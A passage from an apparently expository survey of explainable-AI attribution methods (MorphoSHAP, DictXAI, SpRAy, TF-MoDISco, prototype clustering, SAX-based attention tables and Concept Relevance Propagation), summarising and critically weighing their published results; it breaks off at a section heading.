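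Tables of numbers raise a similar question about what "absent" means. A common approach divides a column into ranges, such as sugar content below 40 grams, from 40 to 80, and above 80. For a product with 70 grams, the unit is "between 40 and 80", and its absence covers both low and high values. If the model responds in opposite ways to these two extremes, the unit's score averages the two responses and hides the difference. Sokol and Flach also found that the position of the boundaries matters. Quartile ranges put a quarter of the data in each bin regardless of the outcome. Decision trees place their boundaries where the outcome changes, and they produced equally uniform groups with far fewer regions. On a dataset of house prices, a tree with 80 regions did better than quartile ranges with 441.

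### Named shapes

A superpixel has a location but no name, so there is no obvious way to compare superpixels from different images. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, replace them with shapes that carry a standard description, such as "small circle" or "large elongated structure". The method has five steps:

1. It extracts shapes with a technique called the tree of shapes. At each brightness level, the technique separates the image into darker and brighter pixels, finds the connected patches on both sides, and fills their holes. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or one inside the other, so they form a tree. The method discards shapes that overlap too much with ones it has already kept.
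2. It assigns each shape to one of eight scale levels according to the share of the image it covers, from less than 1% (level 1) to at least 50% (level 8).
3. It gives each shape one of six labels: elongated, circle, triangle, rectangle, polygon or complex. A set of rules can do this. For instance, a shape more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide is elongated, and a simplified outline with four corners is a rectangle. "Complex" covers whatever is left over. A small neural network trained on artificial shapes can replace the rules.
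4. It estimates a Shapley value for each shape from 1,024 combinations, painting absent shapes mid-grey.
5. It combines the scores of many images into a profile of each class.

The output for one image is a list with entries such as "level 6, elongated, +0.41", which the method can also turn into a template sentence. For the class profile, it first divides each score by the total magnitude of all scores in the image. It then averages the positive scores for every pair of label $g$ and scale $s$ over the images $D_c$ of class $c$:

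$$G_c^{+}(g,s)=\frac{1}{|D_c|}\sum_{x\in D_c}\;\sum_{i:\;g_i=g,\;s_i=s}\max\!\left(\frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j|\phi_j|},\,0\right)$$

A second profile does the same for negative scores. The division gives every image equal weight, so an image whose shapes hardly affected the prediction counts as much as one whose shapes determined it.

Nesting complicates the Shapley values because a pixel stays visible as long as any shape that contains it is present. For example, suppose a model responds only to a round clock face inside a square frame, and both the circle and the square are players. Showing either shape alone raises the output by 1, because the clock face lies inside both, and adding the other changes nothing. Each shape therefore gets 0.5, so the square gets half of the credit although the model ignores the frame.

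Prabhakaran and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, averaging over three networks. The best result among the ten other methods, which included Integrated Gradients and Shapley values for superpixels, appears beside each score:

| Dataset | Insertion (higher is better) | Best other | Deletion (lower is better) | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.876 | 0.847 | 0.126 | 0.144 |
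| Galaxies | 0.876 | 0.843 | 0.116 | 0.074 |
| Satellite images | 0.885 | 0.683 | 0.116 | 0.197 |
| Birds | 0.889 | 0.907 | 0.257 | 0.280 |
| Tissue | 0.820 | 0.552 | 0.144 | 0.139 |

MorphoSHAP has the best insertion scores on four datasets and the best deletion scores on three, but the comparison favours it. Each method adds or removes its own units at each step, and MorphoSHAP's units are shapes. A level 8 shape covers at least half the image, so the first step of the insertion test can restore half the image, while a pixel-based method restores a tiny fraction. Measuring the share of the image restored, as Boyle and colleagues do with words, would remove this advantage. The deletion scores are also less certain than they look, because the same settings produced a score of 0.244 in a separate test on 200 images from ImageNet and the satellite set, about twice the values in the main comparison.

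In the user study, 43 participants had to identify the object in a photograph from only the part that an explanation ranked highest. To control for area, every method revealed as many pixels as MorphoSHAP's top shape contained. Participants were right 89.7% of the time with MorphoSHAP and 91.7% with Grad-CAM, a method that builds a blurry heatmap from a late layer of the network. Two methods that use Shapley values for image regions, ShapBPT and PartitionSHAP, reached 85.6% and 81.6%. Decision times did not differ significantly. When participants saw the heatmaps side by side, they chose MorphoSHAP's as the clearest in 60.1% of trials, ahead of ShapBPT at 24.6% and Grad-CAM at 15.2%.

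Participants judged masked images and heatmaps without names such as "circle" or "rectangle", so these results support the shapes as regions to look at, but not their labels. In other tests, the neural labeller was right for 99.6% of isolated artificial shapes, but for 77.9% of shapes extracted from artificial scenes. On photographs of traffic signs, whose true shapes are standardised, the whole procedure recovered and correctly named 74.4% of the shapes with the neural labeller and 57.0% with the rules.

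Even correct labels leave out much of what distinguishes one class from another. In the class profiles, "complex" was the most common label among the top shapes for residential areas (80%), highways (70%) and industrial sites (68%), which mainly means that the important regions had no simple outline. "Circle" was the most common label for barred spiral galaxies (66%), unbarred tight spirals (70%) and round smooth galaxies (64%), so the labels don't show the bar or the spiral arms that separate these classes. Some of the published profiles are also unreliable. For example, Prabhakaran and colleagues give the share of rectangles for street signs as 46.2% in one place and 10.0% in another.

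A deeper problem is that the labels play no part in the Shapley values. The method greys out everything inside a shape, including colour, texture and any writing, then labels the resulting score with the name of the outline. A red triangular road sign could receive a high score as a "triangle" even if the network relied only on the colour red. Testing whether the outline matters would require a different experiment, such as changing the sign's shape while keeping its colour and lettering. Prabhakaran and colleagues expect the method to work less well when a model relies on fine textures.

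### Patterns that add up to the input

Phrases, superpixels and shapes are pieces of the input, and removing one leaves a gap. Units can also be overlapping patterns that add up to the input, as notes make up a chord, and removing one means subtracting it from the input.

A Fourier basis, for example, describes a signal as a sum of waves, each with one frequency and spanning the whole signal. A score for one of these waves can show that a sound classifier relies on a certain pitch, but not when the pitch occurs. Wavelets are short waves, each with its own position and scale, so their scores show roughly which pitch the classifier relies on and when it occurs. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (Schnake, Schöppenthau et al., 2026) reviews methods of both kinds. In one study, Fourier scores showed that a system for detecting unusual images was sensitive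 to antialiasing, the smoothing of jagged edges. This would have been hard to see in a pixel heatmap, because antialiasing affects edges all over an image.

Fourier and wavelet bases reproduce the input exactly, but their patterns come from mathematics rather than the field being studied. A cardiologist thinks in heartbeats and intervals, which may take dozens of waves to describe. Schnake and colleagues' method, DictXAI, lets the user supply a dictionary of patterns, called atoms. The dictionary can contain many more atoms than the input has values, including near-duplicates with slightly different widths or angles.

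In the first step, the method looks for a few atoms whose weighted sum comes close to the input $x$. With $d_j$ for the atoms and $\alpha_j$ for their weights, it minimises

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big\|x-\sum_{j}\alpha_j d_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j|\alpha_j|$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation. The second penalises large weights and drives most of them to exactly zero, so the choice of atoms is discrete, though the remaining weights are continuous. A larger $\lambda$ selects fewer atoms. This procedure is called sparse coding. Sparse autoencoders replace the search for weights with a trained encoder, and researchers mostly apply them to a network's internal states.

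The sum of the chosen atoms only approximates the input $x$, and the model might give a different prediction for it. The second step therefore adds a residual atom, $d_0 = x-\sum_j\alpha_j d_j$, which contains everything the dictionary missed. With this atom included, the sum equals $x$, so the method explains the prediction for the real input.

The third step passes the scores of the input values on to the atoms. If $R_i$ is the LRP score of input value $x_i$, atom $j$ receives

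$$R_j=\sum_i\frac{\alpha_j\,(d_j)_i}{x_i}\,R_i$$

In other words, each atom gets a share of every score in proportion to how much of that input value it supplies. For an invented example, take an input with two values, (4, 2), and scores of 0.8 and 0.2. The dictionary contains the atoms (1, 1) and (1, 0), and $\lambda$ is 1. Sparse coding then gives the atoms weights of 2 and 1, which leaves a residual of (1, 0):

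| Part of the input | Share of 0.8 | Share of 0.2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2) | 2/4, or 0.4 | 2/2, or 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0) | 1/4, or 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Residual (1, 0) | 1/4, or 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |

The totals still add up to 1. But the residual in this example has the same form as the second atom, and it exists only because the penalty shrinks the weights. Without the penalty, both atoms would have a weight of 2, the residual would be zero, and the second atom would get 0.4. The unexplained share of the prediction therefore depends partly on $\lambda$.

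Atoms can also cancel each other out. Suppose an input value of 1 has a score of 0.5, and two atoms contribute 5 and −4 to that value. The atoms then receive scores of 2.5 and −2.0, which correctly add up to 0.5, but both atoms look far more important than the value they describe. Schnake and colleagues recommend a more stable version of LRP that treats the dictionary and the network's first layer as one layer.

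This redistribution, like summing word scores into phrases, does not run the model again, so it adds no information about the model. Alternatively, one can subtract an atom from the input and measure how the output changes, or compute Shapley values with atoms as players. Schnake and colleagues describe both methods, which need more runs of the model but can detect differences between models that the original scores miss.

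Choosing a dictionary involves trading accuracy against ease of description. Schnake and colleagues compared two dictionaries on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. One had 800 atoms learned from the digits, most of them resembling pen strokes. The other had about 10,000 Gabor filters, small striped patches that fade towards the edge. The learned dictionary had a lower mean squared error (0.017, compared with 0.032) despite being much smaller. However, every Gabor filter has a known angle, size and position, so a user can plot the scores by angle, while a person has to look at a learned stroke and decide what to call it. A low error also doesn't guarantee a low score for the residual, since a network may react strongly to faint details.

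### Removing a watermark

If atoms separate the parts of an image properly, deleting one part should not damage the rest. Schnake and colleagues tested this by adding a watermark to every training image of the digit 6. In separate trials, the watermark was a horizontal stripe, a dotted line or a small signature. A network trained on these images can recognise a 6 by its watermark and then make mistakes when the watermark appears on other digits.

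The researchers learned a dictionary of 400 atoms from the contaminated images and computed a heatmap for each atom. They ranked the atoms by how much their heatmaps overlapped with an oracle mask of the watermark's true position. They then subtracted the top-ranked atoms from the images and trained the network on the result. The main text describes training a new network from scratch, while the supplement describes fine-tuning the old one. In the final test, the watermark appeared on 20% of images, spread evenly across the digits.

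On the stripe, DictXAI's best accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of that of a network trained on clean images. It matched that network on the dotted line and came within 0.2 points on the signature. It reached these results after removing 2.8%, 5.8% and 1.0% of the atoms, respectively. LRP had to remove 7.5%, 9.6% and 5.7% of the pixels to reach its best results, and it left grey marks where the watermark had been. Methods based on Fourier waves, wavelets and square patches did no better than the contaminated network on the stripe and the dotted line, and subtracting their units also distorted the digit.

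Part of DictXAI's advantage probably comes from learning the dictionary on contaminated data. A pattern that recurs in a tenth of the images is common enough for the dictionary to learn an atom for it, while fixed waves can't adapt to it. The experiment also used an oracle mask in place of a human inspector, so it assumes that someone has already found the watermark. It shows how cleanly each type of unit can be removed, but not whether a person reading the explanation would have noticed the watermark. The best number of atoms to remove also came from the test results, which a user would not have in advance.

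### Explaining a heart-signal classifier

The electrocardiogram test comes closer to an explanation that someone could use without already knowing the answer. An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity. Each beat contains a sharp spike called the QRS complex, which can be a sign of heart disease if it lasts unusually long. Schnake and colleagues trained a network on ten-second recordings to distinguish short complexes (at most 85 milliseconds) from long ones (at least 105 milliseconds), and it classified 95.03% of test cases correctly.

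Ordinary LRP scores highlighted the tall parts of the signal in both classes. This showed that the network used the spikes, but a score for a single point cannot express a duration, which is a relation between many points. The dictionary instead contained 300,000 waveforms that varied in position, width and form, and the method could use up to 150 of them per recording. Each waveform had a known width, so the researchers could add up the scores by width.

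The totals suggested that the network mainly detected long complexes and output "short" when it found none. If so, noise that hides the long complexes should push the network towards "short". Adding moderate random noise did shift the outputs in that direction. A poor recording could therefore produce a reassuring result for a patient with a long complex.

An explanation is better supported when it correctly predicts new behaviour than when it only looks convincing. But with two classes, the noise could push the outputs in only two directions, so a wrong explanation would have had a fair chance of predicting the right one. The shift also reversed under very heavy noise, which the explanation had not predicted. The labels need care too, because the dictionary measures a waveform's width at half its height, while doctors measure it near the base. A complex that doctors measure as 100 milliseconds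 wide corresponds to an atom about 50 milliseconds wide.

Atoms are easiest to name when they come from physical measurements. In a third application, Schnake and colleagues built a dictionary from the mass spectra of 23 pure bacterial cultures and used it to explain why a similarity measure matched two mixtures. With the raw spectra, the scores were spread over many species, including some that neither mixture contained. When the researchers filtered out the slowly varying background, the scores concentrated on the species that the mixtures shared. However, a species missing from the dictionary can appear only in the residual or under another species' name.

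DictXAI currently requires fixed-size inputs, so it cannot handle raw text or images of varying dimensions. The number of atoms needed for a given level of detail can also grow exponentially with input size. The dictionary for handwritten digits covered images of 28 by 28 pixels, and an ordinary photograph has hundreds or thousands of times as many pixels.

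## Finding recurring patterns across many attributions

Clustering derives units from the attributions themselves, whereas someone has to build a dictionary before the explanation starts, without knowing which patterns the model will use. A program computes attributions for hundreds or thousands of inputs and groups similar ones, and each group becomes a unit.

Attributions from many inputs can reveal patterns that don't show up in a single explanation. For example, across a thousand reviews of films and laptops, a hypothetical model's scores for "thin" might fall into two groups, negative near "plot" and positive near "laptop".

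### Sorting whole heatmaps

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, introduced Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy) to find models that reach the right answer through an accidental clue. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The method has four steps:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of a class.
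2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size and shape, which leaves fewer values to compare.
3. Group them by spectral clustering. This technique links similar heatmaps and looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.
4. Look for an eigengap. The clustering computes a series of numbers, called eigenvalues, from the links. If the heatmaps form $k$ completely separate groups, exactly $k$ eigenvalues are zero, so a few very small values followed by a jump suggest that many distinct groups.

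A person then looks at the images in each group and works out what they have in common.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to a classifier based on Fisher vectors, a technique older than deep networks, using the horse photographs in the standard PASCAL VOC 2007 dataset. They found four groups of heatmaps. One group highlighted the horse and rider, and another highlighted wooden hurdles and other signs of horse riding. The other two highlighted a line of text naming the photograph's source, which appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Cutting out this text greatly weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse".

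The tag probably produced two groups because SpRAy compares heatmaps location by location. One group contained portrait photographs and the other landscape ones, so resizing would have put the tag in different places. Separate clusters can therefore reflect the same strategy.

The researchers had already noticed the tag in individual heatmaps, so finding it again mainly confirmed that SpRAy works. A second case is more impressive because SpRAy revealed a pattern that people had missed when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes. The researchers had also fine-tuned a neural network that accepts only square images, so they padded the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had large gaps, which led the researchers to the padding. Changing how they padded the images strongly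 affected the network's output.

SpRAy still leaves much of the work to people. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended it to ImageNet because the original required too much manual analysis for so many classes and images. They also point out that whether a feature is a shortcut often depends on what an expert expects of the model. For example, the hurdles are a reasonable hint that a picture contains a horse, but a classifier that relies on them may miss a horse in a field.

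### Recurring segments of DNA

Comparing whole heatmaps works poorly when the same pattern can occur anywhere in the input, as it can in DNA. Proteins called transcription factors help control genes by binding to motifs, which are short patterns of DNA letters. Biologists train networks to predict from the sequence where these proteins bind, then try to learn which motifs the networks use. Looking at single neurons often fails because a network may spread one motif over several neurons, but attributions combine the effects of all neurons.

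TF-MoDISco, which Shrikumar, Tian and colleagues (2018) describe in *Technical Note on Transcription Factor Motif Discovery from Importance Scores (TF-MoDISco)*, turns these attributions into motifs as follows:

1. Cut out high-scoring segments, called seqlets. The program adds up the scores in a sliding window and estimates how large a total noise alone would produce. It takes the strongest window, adds a margin on both sides, discards windows that overlap the result by more than half, and repeats.
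2. Sort the seqlets by their effect. If the network makes several predictions, each seqlet gets a 1, 0 or −1 for each of them, and the program treats each combination separately.
3. Compare the seqlets. A quick method finds each seqlet's 500 nearest neighbours, and a slower one then compares their scores at different alignments and in both reading directions.
4. Cluster them. The program links similar seqlets and searches for densely linked communities, without requiring the user to choose their number.
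5. Align the seqlets in each cluster and average them into a motif. The program trims the edges and then clusters the adjusted seqlets once more.
6. Clean up. It splits clusters that seem to contain two motifs, merges near-duplicates and breaks up small clusters.

The comparison also uses hypothetical scores, which estimate how much a different letter would have contributed at each position. This means two seqlets with different letters can still match if the network was sensitive to the same pattern in both.

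The slower comparison in step 3 uses the continuous Jaccard similarity. For two lists of scores $u$ and $v$,

$$J(u,v)=\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sign}(u_i)\,\operatorname{sign}(v_i)\,\min(|u_i|,|v_i|)}{\sum_i \max(|u_i|,|v_i|)}$$

The numerator adds up the smaller magnitude at each position, counting it as negative where the signs differ. The denominator adds up the larger magnitudes. For (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1), the smaller magnitudes are 1, 1 and 0, and the larger ones are 1, 2 and 1, so the similarity is 2/4 = 0.5. The similarity ranges from −1 for exact opposites to 1 for identical lists.

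Shrikumar and colleagues first tried correlation, but a single large score can dominate it. To show this, they compare (−1, −1, −2, 4, −1, −1, −1) with two other lists. The first, (0, 0, 0, 4, 0, 0, 0), matches it at only one position but has a correlation of 0.98. The second, (−1, −1, −2, 0, −1, −1, −1), matches it at six positions but has a correlation of only 0.87. Jaccard similarity ranks the second list higher, with 7/11 against 4/11 for the first.

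### What counts as a motif

Several default settings decide which patterns appear in the final list:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Share of windows that can become seqlets | 3% to 20% |
| Minimum correlation between the quick and slow comparisons of a seqlet | 0.15 |
| Correlation below which two halves of a cluster become separate motifs | 0.8 |
| Correlation above which two motifs may merge | 0.84 to 0.90, depending on a second similarity measure |
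| Minimum number of seqlets in a motif | 30 |
| Similarity above which a seqlet from a disbanded cluster joins another | 0.2 |

Because of the 3% minimum, the program produces candidate seqlets even for a network that has learned no motifs. A pattern that occurs only 29 times can't become a motif. The program assigns its seqlets to the motif they most resemble if the similarity exceeds 0.2, and drops the rest. This is a loose requirement, since (1, 2, 0) and (1, 1, 1) have a similarity of 0.5. Shrikumar and colleagues based the merging thresholds on what had worked in practice.

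Researchers often add rules of their own. *ChromBPNet*, which presents a network that predicts how accessible DNA is to proteins, used 50,000 seqlets for quick checks of whether the network had learned biases of the laboratory method. For full analyses, it used a million seqlets and a faster version of the program, TF-MoDISco-Lite. *Integrating multi-omic QTLs and predictive models reveals regulatory architectures*, a study of immune cells, required at least 40 to 50 seqlets per motif and excluded motifs that were visually simple or had more than half their letters as G or C. Such rules remove likely noise, but they may also remove real motifs, because some proteins bind GC-rich DNA and a network may rely on a simple pattern.

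A motif can also appear or disappear when researchers retrain the network. *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility* describes a motif for the protein Oct4 that TF-MoDISco found in models of mouse stem cells, but not reliably across models trained on different parts of the data. The motif matched only 132 places in the genome and was left out of further analysis. That is well above the default minimum of 30, so cluster size alone is a poor guide to whether a motif is reliable.

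### Comparisons with known motifs

Biologists can compare the resulting motifs with databases of known ones, but naming a motif this way is often uncertain because related proteins bind almost identical patterns. *Diversity Preservation Recovers Transcription Factor Motifs Across Challenging Confounder Landscapes* (Medina and Benton, 2026) compared an evolutionary method, which searches DNA sequences directly without attributions, with the established tool MEME. When motifs could have any width in the full range, neither method ranked the proteins HNF4A and JUND above their closest relatives. Naming TF-MoDISco's motifs involves the same difficulty.

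A second approach builds the motifs into the network. *A Mechanistically Interpretable Neural Network for Regulatory Genomics* (Tseng, Eraslan and colleagues, 2024) introduces ARGMINN, a network that is penalised during training when two first-layer filters respond to the same stretch of DNA. Each filter then tends to learn one motif, which researchers can read without clustering. On simulated and real data, ARGMINN generally missed the fewest relevant motifs and produced the fewest duplicates. TF-MoDISco recovered many relevant motifs, but less accurately, and it also produced many duplicates and patterns that matched nothing relevant. Tseng and colleagues blame these problems on noisy attributions and fragile clustering.

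However, the two methods were applied to different networks. If TF-MoDISco misses a motif, the network it was applied to may never have learned it, and that network may really use a pattern that biologists don't know. A match with a database makes an explanation more plausible, but it doesn't test whether the explanation is faithful to the network.

Even the usual measure of a match needs care. Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, studied how much of a known motif lies inside the highest-scoring stretch of the same length. If that stretch were in a random place, it would cover on average a fraction

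$$\pi_0=\frac{L}{N-L+1}$$

of a motif of length $L$ in a sequence of length $N$. In a sequence of 512 letters, this is 2.0% for a motif of 10 letters and 3.8% for one of 19. Across 268 transcription factors, the chance level varied 3.6-fold. Han and Kim therefore rescale each result $s$ to $(s-\pi)/(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the chance level, so that 0 means chance and 1 means perfect recovery. Their $\pi$ also allows for the fact that motifs tend to lie near the middle of the sequence.

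An earlier study had classed GATA1 as a partial failure, but in Han and Kim's models it had the second-highest corrected score of five proteins, 0.479. SP1 and TBP scored about −0.04, no better than chance, although their models performed almost as well as the others. The attributions probably didn't cause the low scores. The model for TBP gave random sequences an average score of 0.983, compared with 0.745 for real binding sites, so it can't have depended on the TBP motif, and a clustering program would have had no such motif to find.

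### Prototypes of a model's decisions

Heatmaps and seqlets show where the evidence lies. In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) instead cluster lists of relevance scores, which show how much each channel in one hidden layer of an image classifier contributed to a prediction. They treat each channel as a concept, as in the woodpecker example of Concept Relevance Propagation. Two photographs of flamingos can therefore have similar lists even if the birds stand in different corners.

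For each class, they fit a Gaussian mixture, which describes the relevance lists $\nu$ as several overlapping clouds:

$$p(\nu)=\sum_i \lambda_i\,\mathcal N(\nu;\mu_i,\Sigma_i)$$

Cloud $i$ has a centre $\mu_i$, a shape $\Sigma_i$ and a share $\lambda_i$ of the class. Its centre is a prototype, a typical way for the model to predict the class, and the researchers illustrate it with the nearest training image. They assign a new prediction to the most likely cloud, and the difference $\nu-\mu_i$ shows which concepts the model used more or less than usual. In one example, the model relied more on water and less on red than usual when predicting a flamingo.

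To test the prototypes, Dreyer and colleagues took groups of eight related animal classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted eight prototypes. Coverage is the percentage of new images that they assigned to the right one, where guessing would give about 12.5%. The outlier score measures how well the fitted probabilities separate one class from its relatives, with 50 for chance and 100 for perfect separation. They compared relevance with activation, which measures how strongly a channel responds, whether or not the response affects the prediction:

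| Network | Coverage, relevance | Coverage, activation | Outliers, relevance | Outliers, activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 56.4 | 27.5 | 70.9 | 54.3 |
| ResNet | 66.5 | 39.5 | 78.8 | 57.7 |
| EfficientNet | 71.3 | 36.1 | 82.8 | 57.3 |

Relevance is clearly better here, but the test treats each animal class as a separate strategy. A high score shows that the lists distinguish a lynx from a lion, but it is weaker evidence that several prototypes within one class correspond to different ways of recognising that class. A deletion test on the concepts measures fidelity more directly, and relevance had a smaller advantage there, with 12.2 against 11.9 on VGG and 14.2 against 12.5 on ResNet.

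The prototypes uncovered problems in ImageNet. Predictions of "carton" typically relied on a grey Chinese watermark across the image. Some prototypes showed mislabelled objects, including tigers in the class "tiger cat", which is a kind of domestic cat. The class "Windsor tie" contained so many low-resolution pictures that the network learned to associate blur with ties.

### Turning time series into letters

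A time series, such as a temperature record, isn't made of discrete units like words, but Symbolic Aggregate Approximation (SAX) can convert it into letters. SAX divides the range of values into a few bands and replaces each value with the letter of its band. With three letters, *a* might stand for low, *b* for medium and *c* for high. In *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on these letters. SAX discretises the input before training, so the explanation describes a network trained on letters rather than the original values.

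They then combined the network's attention weights in two ways. Their local method simplifies a single series. It keeps the points with high attention, reduces each run of medium-attention points to a single point, and deletes the rest. Their Global Coherence Representation summarises a whole class. Its simplest form is a table with a row for each letter and a column for each time point. Each cell collects the attention that the letter received at that time in the training examples. A more detailed form has a cell for every pair of letters at every pair of times. For 5 letters and 100 time points, the simple table has 500 cells and the detailed one has 250,000.

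Each table can also classify a new series. The program looks up the cell $G^c_i(x_i)$ for the letter $x_i$ at each time $i$ in the table for class $c$, adds up the values and divides by the highest total that any series could reach:

$$S^c(x)=\frac{\sum_i G^c_i(x_i)}{\sum_i \max_v G^c_i(v)}$$

The class with the highest score wins. The result depends on whether each cell holds the sum or the average of the attention weights. Suppose that at one time point, three training series have the letters *b*, *b* and *c*, with attention weights of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3. Summing gives the more common letter, *b*, the higher value (0.4 versus 0.3), while averaging gives the rarer letter, *c*, the higher value (0.3 versus 0.2). Schwenke and Atzmueller note that sums can hide rare but important values, while averages can exaggerate outliers.

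In 170 runs on 37 datasets, replacing numbers with letters lowered average accuracy only from 63.9% to 62.6%. Despite the similar accuracy, networks trained on letters gave the same answer as those trained on numbers for only 66% of test series. Part of the disagreement may come from ordinary variation between training runs.

Many of the networks had learned little, so the 38 runs with more than 75% accuracy on letters are more informative. The table shows how much accuracy a new network lost when the researchers trained it on the simplified series, for three settings of the local method:

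| Setting | Points removed, all runs | Accuracy lost, all runs | Points removed, better runs | Accuracy lost, better runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 46% | 2.6 points | 48% | 7.1 points |
| Strong | 80% | 4.7 points | 70% | 10.2 points |
| Severe | 97% | 12.6 points | 92% | 26.6 points |

In the better runs, the detailed class tables were 4 to 5 percentage points less accurate than the network when they used sums, and 12 to 16 points less accurate when they used averages. The simple tables were roughly 9 to 11 points less accurate with sums. Choosing the most accurate type of table for each case reduced the gap to 2 to 3 points, but that choice relied on the test results. Even then, the tables gave the same prediction as the network on only 79% of test series. Because they were built from the true labels, they could match the network's accuracy while misclassifying different series.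 Attention weights are also an uncertain measure of importance, as Schwenke and Atzmueller acknowledge, because they leave out what the rest of the network does.

### How clusters can mislead

Clustering favours common patterns, so someone who looks only at the prototypes may miss a dangerous shortcut if it is rare. In the "carton" class, some photographs showed cats sitting in boxes, and the network used the cat as evidence for the carton. Dreyer and colleagues first found these pictures as a group of outliers far from any prototype. The cats got their own prototype only when the researchers increased the number of prototypes.

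Dreyer and colleagues found that adding more prototypes improved coverage and outlier detection, but also made the prototypes vary more when refitted on different parts of the data. Estimates of a cloud's shape also become unreliable when the cloud contains few images. TF-MoDISco doesn't require a preset number of clusters, but its first clustering algorithm gave somewhat unstable results, so the program runs it 200 times and checks how often two seqlets end up together. This repetition makes the clustering of a given set of scores more stable, but doesn't reduce variation between trained networks, which was the problem with Oct4.

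Errors in the attributions also carry over into the clusters. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that someone can alter a network to produce almost any heatmap without changing its predictions. SpRAy could sort such heatmaps into neat groups that don't help explain the network's decisions. Averaging many explanations removes random noise, but an error that affects all of them in the same way will look like a recurring pattern.

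Structure in the data is easily mistaken for structure in the model. Horse photographs differ in orientation and background regardless of the classifier, and some of those differences will carry over into the heatmaps. For this reason, Lapuschkin and colleagues clustered heatmaps rather than raw images, and compared the two. Their strongest evidence came from changing the input, such as moving a tag onto a car, because this tests the classifier itself.

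Statistical tests can narrow the search when there are too many clusters to examine by hand. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026) introduces CUTTIE, which groups a network's internal units into a tree by how similarly their relevance varies. It then tests whether each group's relevance carries information about the true outcome beyond that of the other units in the layer. Testing starts with the whole layer and continues to smaller groups only if the larger group containing them passes, which limits the chance of any false discovery. In a network that predicts DNA accessibility in zebrafish cells, CUTTIE selected 112 of 352 units, and many of their patterns matched motifs of proteins known to be active in the relevant cells.

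In simulations, the units with the highest relevance almost always included some that the network used but that carried no information about the outcome. CUTTIE usually left these out. That helps a biologist who wants to know which of the network's patterns are informative about real cells, but someone looking for Clever Hans behaviour needs to find the units that the network relies on for no good reason.

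## Routing attributions through concepts inside the network

The relevance lists that Dreyer and colleagues clustered show how much each channel of a hidden layer contributed to a prediction, but not which pixels the channel drew on. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), the method behind the woodpecker example, traces each channel's share of the prediction back to the input, producing one heatmap per channel instead of a single heatmap.

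### One heatmap per channel

In ordinary LRP, neuron $j$ passes its relevance $R_j$ back to each neuron $i$ in proportion to $z_{ij}$, the part of its total input $z_j$ that comes from $i$. CRP adds a switch, $m_j$:

$$R_{i\leftarrow j}(x\mid\theta)=\frac{z_{ij}}{z_j}\,m_j\,R_j(x\mid\theta)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\theta$ is a set of conditions, such as "class dog, channel 274". The switch is 1 if neuron $j$ belongs to a selected channel and 0 if it doesn't. In layers without conditions, every switch is 1. The backward pass therefore runs normally from the class score to the chosen layer, drops the relevance of the channels that weren't selected there, and continues to the pixels.

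Suppose a network has two pixels, two channels and an output of 0.80. The "red" channel has a relevance of 0.50 and gets 80% of its input from pixel A. The "stripes" channel has a relevance of 0.30 and gets half of its input from each pixel.

| | Pixel A | Pixel B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map for "red" | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Map for "stripes" | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Ordinary heatmap | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

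The maps for all channels in a layer add up to the ordinary heatmap, and the sum of one map is that channel's contribution to the prediction. Contributions can be added only within one layer, because each layer passes on the whole prediction and adding channels from two layers would count it twice.

The totals can correct the impression a heatmap gives. The woodpecker's heatmap is strongest on the head, but the most relevant feature was the dotted texture of its plumage. The "red spot" channel also responded to a red stripe in the tail. A user can set conditions in several layers to see which lower channels contribute to a given channel. For a photograph of a bee-eater, Achtibat and colleagues traced a channel they named "animal on branch" to lower channels for colourful feathers and horizontal wood.

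They also tested whether the extra detail helps people. They trained one of two classifiers to rely on a thick black border around the image, then asked 25 people per explanation method whether the border had affected particular predictions. With CRP maps and example images, people recognised 89.1% of the affected predictions and 72.6% of the unaffected ones. Grad-CAM came second with 74.9% and 52.6%. Integrated Gradients gave 53.7% and 49.7%, about as good as guessing. However, the participants knew to look for the border, and finding an unknown shortcut is harder.

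### Channels with several meanings

CRP treats each channel as a single concept. Achtibat and colleagues make this assumption for simplicity, but their own results include an exception. Channel 361 in a late layer of VGG-16 responds to the pale watermarks on many ImageNet photographs, and the network uses it to recognise safes, whistles, mops and can openers. The network also uses this channel for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it to remove the watermark shortcut could damage legitimate predictions.

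The name of such a channel depends on how someone chooses the example images. The images that activate this group of channels most strongly suggested the name "white strokes". Achtibat and colleagues prefer images in which a channel is most relevant to the prediction, and these suggested "written characters". The second name describes the most common use better, but the first also covers the whiskers and the web. Choosing examples separately for each class avoids the need for a single name.

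A concept can also span several channels. In another layer, four channels respond to buttons and keys, but the network uses them differently. Two channels that respond most to round buttons count as evidence for a remote control, while one that responds most to keyboard keys counts against it. The signs are reversed for a laptop. Merging these channels because they respond to similar images would lose this distinction.

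### Directions, factors and sparse autoencoders

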